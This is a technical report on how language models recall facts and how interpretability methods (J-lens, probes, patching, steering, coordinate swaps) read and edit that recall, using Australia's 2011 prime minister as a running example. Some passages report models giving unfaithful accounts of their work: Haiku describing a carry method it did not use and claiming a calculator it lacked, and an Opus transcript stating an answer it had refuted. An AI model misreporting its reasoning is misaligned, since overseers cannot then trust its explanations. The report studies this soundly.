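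Probes and the J-lens can give opposite readings of the same activation. In another experiment, the researchers built probes for properties such as verb tense and programming language, and removed the part of each probe that lay in J-space. Sentences in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. When the researchers told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, the word "python" rose sharply in the J-lens ranking, but the probe for Python code hardly moved.

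The lens detected what the model had been told to imagine, and the probe detected properties of the text. Likewise, if a model is prompted to imagine that Rudd governed throughout 2011, a high rank for "Rudd" in the J-lens may reflect the instruction rather than a change in the model's record of who held office.

### Known but not stated

A model may also store a fact and still give the wrong answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, propose a way to measure this. They collect right and wrong candidate answers to a question, let a scoring method rate each one, and count how often it prefers a right answer to a wrong one:

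$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(\text{right}) > S(\text{wrong})}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can also use its activations. The researchers say a model has hidden knowledge if some internal score has a clearly higher average $K$ than every external score.

They tested versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct answer if it was missing, and used another language model to judge which answers were correct. One external score was the probability of generating the answer. A second adjusted that probability for length, and a third was the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal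 score came from a linear probe that reads an activation after the model has processed both the question and a candidate answer.

Gemma's scores for "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" show how the methods differ. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
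| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The probability of generating an answer ranks the right answer higher in three pairs, the probability of "True" does so in five, and the probe does so in all eight. The model would answer "BMW" about three times in four, while "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 samples.

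The probe had a higher average $K$ than any external score for all three models and all four types of question. The relative gap averaged 40 percent, ranging from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. In 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it. This fell to 7.2 percent under stricter conditions, which also required the model to give that answer a probability below 1 percent.

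These last figures are more surprising when there are more wrong candidates. With four wrong candidates, as for the Volvo, a random ranking would put a single right answer first one time in five. The average gap is firmer evidence, because random scores give a $K$ of about 0.5 however many candidates there are. The probe was also trained on right answers that the model had given as its first choice. If it had learned only to favour likely outputs, it would have ranked answers that the model never produced near the bottom.

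A fairer comparison might narrow the gap. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but the study tried only three, and the researchers trained only the probe on labelled examples. The probe is also not very good at finding right answers. The correct answer was among the 1,000 samples for 44.3 percent of questions, but the probe chose it for only 23.7 percent, compared with 21.2 percent when the model gave its most likely answer. Gekhman and colleagues also acknowledge that their method takes a lot of computation, which limited them to fairly small models, and that misjudging a single candidate answer can change whether a question counts as perfectly known.

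The main limitation for studying recall is that the probe is applied after the model has read the candidate answer. A high score for "Julia Gillard" would show that the model can recognize her name as the right answer, but not that the name was already in the activation at "was", where the model has to retrieve it unaided. Hidden knowledge in this sense is an ability to recognize an answer, so a model could have it even if a lens correctly finds no trace of the name before the model reads it.

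The questions were also hard, and the models got about four in five wrong. A large gap seems unlikely for Gillard because she is so well documented, though one could well exist for a junior minister in her government.

A model's stated answer can also differ from the one it has openly worked out. In a transcript from Claude Opus 4.6 that Gurnee and colleagues used to test an auditing tool, the model derived the correct answer to a geometry problem, 24, several times but kept writing 48 and gave 48 as its final answer. Scoring only the final answer would count this as a failure to solve the problem.

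### Whether the model gives a name at all

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that affect an answer without representing any candidate for it. They built a replacement model in which 30 million features, most inactive at any one time, replace the MLP neurons, and traced how these features activate one another on a given prompt. They then tested the resulting hypotheses about the original model by changing the corresponding features there.

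When asked which sport is played by Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, Haiku responded with an apology for not finding a record of him. A group of "can't answer" features promoted this response. They appear to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball".

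The researchers then strengthened the known-answer features on the Batkin question, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Weakening the same features on the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". The features therefore help determine whether the model answers, but they do not contain the answer.

This mechanism can also explain some errors. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Several of the known-answer features were weakly active, probably because the model recognized his name, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the known-answer features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

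A model could make this error if asked who was prime minister of Australia in 1895. The country had no prime minister before 1901, but the model might recognize "Australia" and "prime minister" and produce a name anyway. A model could also retrieve "Gillard" for 2011 but decline to answer if an experimenter suppressed the known-answer features. A lens might then show her name clearly even though the model never states it.

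When the prompt was not formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". "The prime minister of Australia in 2011 was" also lacks that format, so the features that favour declining to answer may play little part in how the model completes it.

These circuits are only part of the explanation. Activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and many of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

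### The model's explanation of its answer

The same study compares a model's explanation with its internal computation. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one group of features estimates that the sum is near 92. Another group uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The model outputs 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the method taught in schools, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The researchers traced the features again for the conversation that included this question and found the same two groups active, with no carrying step.

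The explanation is partly right, because the model did combine the 6 and the 9, but it leaves out the rough estimate. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, while training separately shaped the mechanism it uses to add. There is no obvious reason for the explanation to match the mechanism.

The reasoning a model writes before its answer can be just as unreliable. On a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and its features suggested that it was guessing. But on a problem that involved the square root of 0.64, the features showed that the model did find the square root of 64, as its written steps implied.

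A model might answer "Gillard" for 2011 and explain that she replaced Rudd in June 2010 and governed until June 2013. These dates are correct, but they do not show that the model used them to choose her name. "Gillard" is already in the text when the model writes the explanation, so it can recall facts that fit her. An experimenter could test this by intervening to change the answer to "Rudd", ending the intervention, and then asking for an explanation. If the model justified "Rudd" with false dates, the explanation would depend on the stated name and reveal little about how the model recalled it.

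### Does simple recall pass through J-space?

The Spanish experiment suggests that models use J-space for some tasks but not others. It is unclear which group factual recall belongs to. Gurnee and colleagues list one-step factual recall among the tasks that can proceed without J-space, which they call automatic, but one of their results seems to conflict with this.

They tested the role of J-space by removing much of its contents. At each token position, over a range of layers, they found the ten most active J-lens vectors and removed the activation's component along each. They kept any token that was among the model's ten most likely outputs in a normal run, to disrupt internal reasoning without deleting the word the model was about to produce. The light, medium and heavy versions covered different ranges of layers.

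They tried this on fourteen tasks. Even the heavy version had almost no effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, or on SQuAD, in which the model finds an answer in a given passage. It also had little effect on classifying sentiment or picking the odd one out. On TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, Sonnet 4.5 fell well below the normal score of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance fell similarly on translation, summarization and two-hop questions, with accuracy on the last dropping to nearly zero. MMLU and TriviaQA both test factual knowledge, so the results don't fit a simple rule that recall does or does not need J-space.

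One explanation is that recognizing an answer depends less on J-space than producing one. MMLU lists the possible answers and SQuAD includes the answer in the passage, but on TriviaQA the model has to produce the answer itself. On maths problems, removing J-space contents also did much less damage when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because the written steps replaced results it would otherwise have had to hold internally. Gekhman and colleagues found a related difference in unmodified models, which were better at judging a candidate answer than at assigning a high probability to generating it. If so, a model without J-space could still choose between Gillard and Rudd from a list but would often fail when asked, without a list, who was prime minister in 2011.

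Alternatively, many TriviaQA questions may take more than one step. Trivia writers often describe a subject indirectly, so the model has to identify a film or a person before it can look up the fact. The damage would then come from these unstated steps, and one-step recall could still be automatic. The model would correctly name Australia's prime minister in 2011 and fail only on questions such as "Which party did Australia's prime minister in 2011 lead?"

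The procedure may also have deleted some answers. It spared only tokens that the model was likely to output at the position being edited. At "was", that would protect "Julia" but not "Gillard", which becomes a likely output only after "Julia". At earlier positions, such as the year, neither would be a likely next token, so the procedure could remove both if the model had already retrieved them. In that case, the TriviaQA result would show that a retrieved name passes through J-space on its way to the output, but not that the lookup depends on any other concept there.

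Format could also explain part of the difference. An MMLU answer is a single letter, which a guess gets right a quarter of the time, while a trivia answer often takes several tokens, any of which can be wrong, and is almost never guessed correctly. But the written maths solutions were also long, and they were much less affected than the short direct answers, so length cannot be the whole explanation.

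The difference between recognizing an answer and producing one fits more of these results than any other explanation, but it does not rule the others out. Swaps described later in this report change the answers to some one-step questions about countries, which suggests that one-step recall at least sometimes uses J-space. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that an automatic task could be defined as one that does not depend on J-space. Under that definition, calling a task automatic does not explain why it is independent of J-space. The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot predict whether a given computation will use J-space.

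Testing the same facts in several formats would separate these explanations better than comparing MMLU with TriviaQA. An experimenter could ask the model who was prime minister of Australia in 2011, ask it to choose between Gillard and Rudd, and ask which party governed, removing the same J-space contents each time. A second run would repeat the removal but leave every token of both names intact at all positions. If the model failed the open question in the first run and answered it correctly in the second, the procedure had been deleting the answer. If it failed the open question in both runs but could still choose between the two names, producing the name would depend on other contents of J-space, such as the country, the office or the year.

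## Overwriting the recalled name

If a model answers wrongly after an experimenter removes its Gillard feature, the removal may simply have disrupted the computation. Replacing her feature with one for Tony Abbott is a more specific test, because the model should then output "Tony", a wrong answer that few kinds of damage would produce.

An experimenter can insert another name by copying an activation from a second prompt, by adding a vector, or by swapping the amounts of two vectors. These methods differ mainly in how much they change besides the name.

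### Copying an activation from another prompt

Activation patching, like causal tracing, copies a vector from one run into another. Abbott was prime minister throughout 2014, so an experimenter could copy the vector at "was" from a 2014 run into the 2011 run.

A common way to measure the effect is to ask how much of the difference between the two runs the patch closes. Let $D$ be the score of "Tony" minus the score of "Julia":

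$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{2011}}{D_{2014} - D_{2011}}$$

As an invented example, suppose $D$ is −3 for 2011 and +4 for 2014. A patch with a recovery of 0.5 raises $D$ to +0.5, and the model outputs "Tony". If $D$ were only +2 for 2014, the same recovery would raise $D$ only to −0.5, and the model would still output "Julia".

Every vector that this method inserts is one that the model computed itself, so the later layers receive something fairly normal. But the year comes along with the name. To copy less, the experimenter can choose a few directions, put them in the columns of a matrix $V$, and change only the part of the activation that lies in their span:

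$$h \leftarrow h + P\,(h' - h), \qquad P = VV^\dagger$$

Here $h'$ is the vector from the other run, and $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, a generalized inverse that exists even when $V$ is not square.

### Adding a steering vector

Steering, the addition of some multiple of a vector $v$, needs no second run once the experimenter has $v$. One way to obtain it is to average the activations for prompts with one answer and subtract the average for prompts with another:

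$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{Abbott}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{Gillard})$$

If all the prompts asked who was prime minister, the Abbott prompts would be about later years than the Gillard prompts, and $v$ would also contain that difference in years. Including prompts about other offices can reduce this problem. For example, Abbott is also the answer to "The leader of the opposition in Australia in 2011 was", and Gillard is the answer to "The deputy prime minister of Australia in 2008 was".

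The edit also has to be made at the right layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests this in Claude Opus 4.5 on an arithmetic prompt, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, by adding steering vectors built from averages like these at one layer at a time. The vectors for the final answer changed the output only when added in the last few layers, while those for intermediate results worked in earlier layers. An edit to a recalled name could also work only in a narrow range of layers, so a failure at one layer is little evidence that the edit would fail at others.

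### Exchanging two names

The coordinate swap exchanges the amounts of two concept vectors in a single activation. Put the two vectors in the columns of $V$. The coordinates $c$ are the amounts of each vector that best account for the activation, and the swap writes them back in the opposite order:

$$c = V^\dagger h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V(\text{swap}(c) - c)$$

Anything perpendicular to both vectors stays the same.

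Here is an illustrative example with three-entry vectors. Let Gillard be (1, 0, 0), Abbott (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation $h$ (2.6, 0.8, 3). The two names overlap, as we might expect for two Australian politicians. Since

$$2 \times (1, 0, 0) + 1 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.6, 0.8, 0)$$

the coordinates are (2, 1). After the swap they are (1, 2), so the activation becomes (2.2, 1.6, 3). A readout that takes the inner product with each name's vector gave Gillard 2.6 and Abbott 2.2 before the swap, and it gives Gillard 2.2 and Abbott 2.6 afterwards. The third entry, which might represent the year, is still 3.

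The table compares this with other edits to the same activation. The patch uses an invented 2014 vector, (2.2, 1.6, 5).

| Edit | New activation | Gillard score | Abbott score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2.6, 0.8, 3) | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Copy the 2014 vector | (2.2, 1.6, 5) | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Add 2 × Abbott | (3.8, 2.4, 3) | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Swap | (2.2, 1.6, 3) | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Swap at double strength | (1.8, 2.4, 3) | 1.8 | 3.0 |

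Copying the 2014 vector also changes the third entry. Adding Abbott's vector raises his score above Gillard's, but it also raises hers because the two vectors overlap. The swap lowers Gillard's score and raises Abbott's. In this example the two scores are exchanged exactly because both vectors have length 1, which may not be true of vectors taken from a model.

The formula simplifies to

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + (c_G - c_A)(v_A - v_G)$$

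where $G$ stands for Gillard and $A$ for Abbott. A swap is therefore a form of steering whose strength depends on how much more Gillard than Abbott the activation contains. It does almost nothing on a prompt about the capital of France, where both amounts should be close to zero, whereas a steering vector has the same size on every prompt. But if Abbott is already more active than Gillard at some position, the swap makes him less active there. An experimenter who swaps at every position should check for this.

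A further possibility is to edit a description of the activation. The reconstructor that Kantamneni and colleagues train turns a description into a vector, so an experimenter could change the wording and add the difference between the two reconstructions:

$$h \leftarrow h + R(\text{edited description}) - R(\text{original description})$$

In principle, this edit could swap the roles in "Gillard is prime minister and Abbott leads the opposition" while leaving both people present, which swapping the amounts of two name vectors can't do. But the edit would be misleading if the original description contained claims with no basis in the activation.

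### Changing which sport the model names

Gurnee and colleagues tested a similar edit on the task in which Sonnet 4.5 thinks of a sport and then names it. The model normally answered "Soccer", but it answered "Rugby" when they swapped the J-lens vectors for the two words at every token position.

The researchers repeated the swap across fourteen categories, including countries, animals and languages. The replacement was always an item outside the model's ten most likely outputs, so the swap could not succeed merely because the replacement was already a likely answer. The swap moved the replacement into the top five outputs in 88 percent of trials.

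Another version tested which part of a concept's representation was responsible. For each concept, the researchers recorded the activation just before the model replied to "Tell me about" that concept, then subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the resulting vector into a sum of 16 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The first part, which lies in J-space, typically accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance. They then made the swaps along each part, scaling all the changes to the same size:

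| Vectors used for the swap | Replacement reached the top five |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder | 5% |

The 5 percent of swaps along the remainder that succeeded seem to have worked by causing later layers to write the new concept into J-space. When the researchers repeated the swaps while holding the relevant J-lens coordinates at their normal values in every layer and at every position, the success rate fell to zero.

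An item in the top five is not necessarily the one the model outputs, so the rate of changed answers could be well below 88 percent. The J-lens also selects directions that tend to make the model produce a word, and the researchers had removed the strongest of these from the remainder, so it is less surprising that the remainder rarely did so. They also scaled both parts to the same length, so the comparison measures the effect per unit of length. In the original concept vectors, the remainder is nearly four times as long as the J-space part.

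Still, the remainder contains most of what distinguishes one concept from another, and a probe could probably use it to identify "Rugby", but editing it would be a poor way to change the answer.

### Why choosing an item differs from recalling a fact

Any sport is a correct answer to the first request, so nothing in the prompt favours "Soccer". Once the model has chosen it, the model only has to carry that choice forward to its output. If an experimenter replaces the choice everywhere, later layers have little information for recovering the original.

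The edit leaves the tokens "Australia" and "2011" in the prompt, and attention heads in later layers can use them to raise the score of Gillard's first name, "Julia", again. Suppose "Julia" leads "Tony" by 4 points and a swap puts "Tony" ahead by 1. If later heads then add 2 points to the score of "Julia", the model still outputs "Julia", although the edit worked as intended at the layer where the experimenter made it.

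Recall may also rely less on the vectors swapped in the experiment. Anthropic lists "recalling simple facts" among the things a model does without much use of J-space, although the TriviaQA result suggests exceptions. The 88 percent is therefore not an estimate of how often a swap would replace Gillard.

The request to think of something, which is missing from a sentence that ends in "was", also matters. It is an instruction to hold a concept in mind and report it, and the J-lens finds representations that are available for such reports.

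### Scaling one attention head

An older method changes how strongly a model favors one of two answers, without inserting a new one. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave GPT-2 and Pythia models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London", then asked for Poland's capital. A model could copy "London" from the prompt or recall "Warsaw" from its weights.

They looked for attention heads that raised the score of one answer or the other, and multiplied the head's contribution by a constant. If $a_k$ is the output of head $k$, this amounts to

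$$h \leftarrow h + (\alpha - 1)\,a_k$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 removes the head's contribution, and setting $\alpha$ to 2 doubles it. Scaling a single head could make the model give the answer in the prompt more often, up to 88 percent of the time.

The equivalent Australian prompt would first state that Abbott was prime minister in 2011. Strengthening one head might then make the model output "Abbott", and weakening it might bring back "Gillard". This would show that the head affects whether the model copies or recalls. Scaling the head would not overwrite a recalled name, because "Abbott" came from the prompt, and scaling it by any amount would probably not produce "Rudd".

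### Changing one fact about an entity

A Gillard vector presumably represents more than her name, since the model also has to recall her party, her profession and when she governed. Replacing the vector may change all of these together. RAVEL, a benchmark that Huang and colleagues published in 2024, tests whether an edit can change just one.

In a test of this kind, an experimenter takes some features from the activation for Tokyo and patches them into the activation for Paris. If the features represent only the country, the model should now say that Paris is in Japan but still say that its people speak French. RAVEL averages two rates, the share of edits that change the intended attribute and the share of other attributes that stay the same:

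$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{cause} + \text{isolation})$$

Copying the whole activation would at best change every attribute, which scores 0.5. Making no edit also scores 0.5. An edit has to separate the attributes to score much higher.

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) used the benchmark on four open sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small. They selected features to change a city's country without changing its continent, or the reverse. They had difficulty matching even the performance of the model's individual neurons with these features, and none performed nearly as well as directions they had trained specifically for the task.

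GPT-2 small is very small, and better autoencoders for larger models might separate facts more cleanly. But the result suggests that a feature's label may not describe everything the feature affects. A feature labelled "Australian Labor Party" could be active whenever the model processes Gillard, and replacing it could change her name or her dates as well as her party.

### Does the edit merely force a word?

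A J-lens vector for "Rugby" tends, by construction, to make a model output "Rugby". The swap may only push that word into the output, in which case it isn't evidence of how the model stores its choice. The sport experiment cannot rule this out, because the word the researchers swapped is also the answer.

In a more informative experiment, Gurnee and colleagues implanted a thought in the model's activations and had the model name it. In one case they used the J-lens vector for "lightning". The model output the word only at the point in its reply where it named the thought. If the vector simply forced the word, it should have appeared sooner.

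A rhyming couplet gives a clearer case. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model normally ended the next line with "coming fight", and the J-lens showed "fight" before the model had written any of that line. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the edit also changed the word before the rhyme.

In a third experiment, the model chose between A and B. It read that it had previously chosen A and that the outcome had made it happy or sad, and it had to repeat that choice or switch. When the researchers replaced the active vectors for repeating with those for switching, the model answered "B" instead of "A". Replacing the active vectors for switching with those for repeating changed the answer from "B" to "A".

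In the last two experiments, the model used the inserted concept to work out a different word. Editing an earlier step in factual recall, such as the country, tests whether the model does the same there. When the edited name is itself the answer, an experimenter can at least run the Gillard–Abbott swap on a prompt such as "The capital of Australia is" and check that the model still answers "Canberra".

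### Dormant pathways

A patch can produce the expected answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use, a problem that Makelov, Lange and Nanda described in 2023. A small constructed network shows how this happens.

Let $x$ be −1 for the 2011 prompt and +1 for the 2014 prompt. The network has three units and an output $y$. A negative output means "Gillard", and a positive one means "Abbott":

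$$u = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2u_2 + u_3$$

The first unit contains the right information but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so only the third actually does.

Now suppose an experimenter patches along the direction (1, 1, 0), which involves only the first two units:

| Run | Units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 (Gillard) |
| 2014 | (1, 0, 1) | +1 (Abbott) |
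| 2011, patched along (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, −1) | +1 (Abbott) |

The patch reads the difference between the prompts from the first unit and writes half of it into the second unit, which is normally inactive. The output exactly matches that of the 2014 run, so a recovery score would be 1. But the third unit, which normally determines the answer, still represents Gillard.

Removing the direction instead of patching it would not expose the mistake, because removal turns the units into (−0.5, 0.5, −1) and moves the output from −1 to 0, which makes the direction look necessary as well. A better control is to patch the parts of the direction separately. Patching either unit alone does nothing, because the first doesn't affect the output and the second is 0 in both runs. A direction is suspect if it works only by combining a part that doesn't affect the output with a part that is inactive.

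Makelov and colleagues found such cases in real models, including in factual recall, and argued that they should be common. Wu and colleagues objected in a 2024 reply that the proposed definition of an illusion can include even explanations most researchers would find intuitive. They also attributed the examples from real models to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their directions.

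The reply weakens the claim that these illusions are widespread, but the constructed network still shows that a changed answer isn't enough. The risk seems greatest when an experimenter searches for whichever direction changes the answer best, because that search can find a mixture like (1, 1, 0). The J-lens does not search for a direction that works on the test prompt, but it does choose vectors by the effect they would have on the output, and an inactive unit can have a large effect when activated.

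For Gillard and Abbott, an experimenter could compare the swap with a patch of the whole vector from 2014, which contains only values that the model produces itself. If the swap changes the name, it should affect activity in later layers much as the patch does. Similar outputs with very different activity in those layers would suggest that the swap changes the name through computation the model doesn't normally use.

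### Later layers that restore the answer

Models often partly recover from an edit. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled one attention layer in a model that was recalling facts, a later layer could compensate, which they called the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024) found similar repair after removing individual attention heads in several families of models, though it was incomplete and varied considerably between prompts.

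Part of this repair comes from the final normalization and doesn't require a second stored copy of the fact. The normalization divides the vector by its size. If an experimenter removes a large component, the vector becomes shorter, so the normalization scales up everything that remains, including any smaller contributions to "Julia".

An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the Gillard feature was unused. One control is to measure Gillard's score immediately after the edit and again at each later layer. If the score drops and then rises, later layers have restored it. If it never drops, the edit probably missed the representation the model was using.

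Another control is to repeat the edit in every later layer, which removes anything the model writes back along those directions. In several experiments, Gurnee and colleagues applied their swaps at every position across a range of layers. This makes the output more likely to change, but leaves less of the computation to run normally. A swap at one layer tests whether the model uses the new name even though later layers can restore the old one, which a repeated swap prevents. Reporting both results would show how much of the edit the later layers undo.

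Later layers can also turn a partial edit into an all-or-nothing result. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, proposed testing whether concepts enter J-space abruptly as an input gradually becomes stronger. An analysis that Gurnee and colleagues added later mixed the initial vectors of two countries, $A$ and $B$, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by the country:

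$$e = (1 - \alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

They increased $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 for 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. In the early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other. From about 38 percent of the way through the network, it stayed near one country until $\alpha$ reached a threshold, then switched abruptly to the other. At the most ambiguous mixture, the activation for each prompt usually settled near one country instead of halfway between the two.

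This was a change to the input, and an edit in the middle layers might behave differently. But if names have similar thresholds, adding a little of the Abbott feature in an early layer could have no visible effect, while adding slightly more could change the answer. The success rate at one strength would then partly measure how many prompts had passed their thresholds. Testing a range of strengths avoids mistaking a weak edit for an irrelevant feature.

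### Edits that are too strong

A strong enough vector can dominate any prompt. Leaving aside the learned scaling in the normalization, an activation approaches the steering vector's own direction as the strength grows:

$$\frac{h + \alpha v}{\lVert h + \alpha v \rVert} \rightarrow \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert} \quad \text{as } \alpha \rightarrow \infty$$

In the three-entry example, the third entry makes up about 74 percent of the activation's length before the edit. Adding 10 times the Abbott vector reduces this to about 24 percent, although the entry is still 3. If that entry represents the year, later layers receive a much weaker year signal relative to everything else. The model might then output "Tony" for 2011, for 1950 or for an unrelated question.

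The usual control is to make an equally large change in an unrelated direction. If a random vector of the same length also removes "Julia", her disappearance is weak evidence of any effect specific to Abbott. Gurnee and colleagues varied the strength of each type of vector in their experiments with implanted thoughts. The remainder outside J-space produced few reports of the concept even at several times the strength that worked for J-lens vectors, so size alone did not explain why the J-lens vectors worked.

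When the researchers silenced the attention heads that relay J-lens vectors, the model's most likely next token changed at 5 percent of positions in ordinary text, compared with 2 percent when they silenced random heads. This effect was small compared with the large drop in reports of implanted thoughts. Removing active J-lens vectors made Haiku 4.5 less coherent before it changed the descriptions of experience being studied, whereas larger Claude models remained coherent under a moderate version of the edit.

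Applied to the Australian question, the same edit should change the scores of Gillard and Abbott much more than those of Rudd and Howard, and it should not change the answers to unrelated questions. If the scores of all the other names rose, that would suggest the edit had only weakened the recall of Gillard.

### How reliable is steering?

Even a well-controlled edit may work on one phrasing and fail on another. In 2025, Braun and colleagues compared steering vectors built from seven types of prompt. All seven moved the model's behaviour in the intended direction on average, but the effect varied greatly between inputs and often went the opposite way.

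They also found a way to predict which vectors would work. A steering vector is usually an average of differences between pairs of activations:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i$$

Steering worked better when the individual differences $d_i$ pointed in similar directions. If the difference between Abbott and Gillard points one way for questions about prime ministers and another way for questions about elections, the average difference may represent neither well. An experimenter can check whether the differences align before steering.

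Da Silva and colleagues (2025) found that results also vary between models. They tried three steering methods on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse. The original studies of these methods had tested only a handful of models.

Neither study exchanged one recalled name for another, so we can't get a failure rate for the Gillard–Abbott swap from their results. A swap adapts its size to each activation, so it may well be more reliable than a fixed steering vector. But an average over phrasings could hide opposite effects. If a swap raised the score of "Tony" by 6 on half the prompts and lowered it by 2 on the other half, the average would rise by 2, even though the edit pushed half of the answers away from Abbott.

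## Changing the country or an unstated person so that a different answer follows

Inserting an Abbott vector may only push the word "Tony" into the output. Editing an intermediate step avoids this problem. In "The party of the prime minister of Australia in 2011 was", that step is Gillard, whom researchers call a bridge entity because she connects the question to the answer. If the Abbott vector could only force out his name, the model would output "Tony" here too. To output "Liberal", the model has to get from Abbott to his party.

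The same reasoning applies to the country. If an experimenter exchanges Australia for Canada and the model names a Canadian prime minister, that name appears in neither the prompt nor the label of the inserted vector. These constructed cases show what should happen if later layers use the edited step normally:

| Question | Edit | Normal answer | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime minister of Australia in 2011 | Australia → Canada | Julia Gillard | Stephen Harper |
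| Prime minister of Australia in 2017 | Australia → Canada | Malcolm Turnbull | Justin Trudeau |
| Party of Australia's prime minister in 2011 | Gillard → Abbott | Labor | Liberal |
| Party of Australia's prime minister in 2011 | Gillard → Rudd | Labor | Labor |

A Canada vector might favour the most famous Canadian prime minister, in which case the model would give the same name in both Canadian rows. If it gives Harper for 2011 and Trudeau for 2017, it has combined the new country with the year in the original prompt.

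The party question has a weakness: Australia has only two large parties, so a model could output "Liberal" by default if the edit only removes Gillard. Replacing her with Rudd controls for this, because he was also Labor and the answer should not change. If it changes to "Liberal", the edit has damaged the computation.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Lindsey and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model outputs "Austin". It could do so by first identifying Texas, or it could have memorized a similar sentence.

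Using their replacement model, the researchers traced which features raised the activity of which others. They grouped features with related meanings by hand, and the main connections were:

$$\text{Dallas} \rightarrow \text{Texas}, \qquad \text{capital} \rightarrow \text{say a capital}, \qquad \text{Texas} + \text{say a capital} \rightarrow \text{say Austin}$$

The "say" groups promote particular outputs, whereas the Texas group represents the state. The researchers then tested this diagram on the original model in three steps:

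1. They inhibited one group at a time, by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activity. Inhibiting Dallas lowered the activity of Texas and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" lowered "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left Texas largely unchanged.
2. They replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt and traced the features again. The new diagram had the same shape, with California in place of Texas and Sacramento in place of Austin.
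3. They returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California features from the Oakland prompt. The model output "Sacramento".

The third step, checking the model's output, is the most convincing. Lindsey and colleagues hold activations at altered values up to a chosen layer, so some of the effects on other features follow automatically from the diagram. The effect on the output does not, and they regard it as the most important check.

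Other replacements for Texas also worked, but some that were not US states needed a stronger injection. The researchers suggest that these features fit less naturally into the mechanism the prompt activates. For the Australian question, Canada should therefore be a better replacement than the United States, which has no prime minister.

The researchers also found that the model used shortcut reasoning alongside the two-step route. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the route through Texas adds 5 to the score of "Austin" and a direct association with Dallas adds 3. Replacing Texas with California moves the 5 points to "Sacramento", which then leads by 5 to 3. If the direct association added 6 instead, the model would still output "Austin", even though the edit had changed the state as intended. A failed swap can therefore mean that a shortcut outweighed the step the experimenter changed.

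### How often swaps of an unstated step succeed

The Dallas experiment studied one prompt carefully. Gurnee and colleagues tested many more, using J-lens vectors and the coordinate swap. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the J-lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider vector for the ant vector at every token, the model's top output changed from "8" to "6".

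Another prompt, written in Chinese, called for the opposite of "small". The J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. Swapping them for "long" and "longer" changed the output to the Chinese word for "long". This is weaker evidence of a separate step, because the English and Chinese words for the same concept may have similar vectors.

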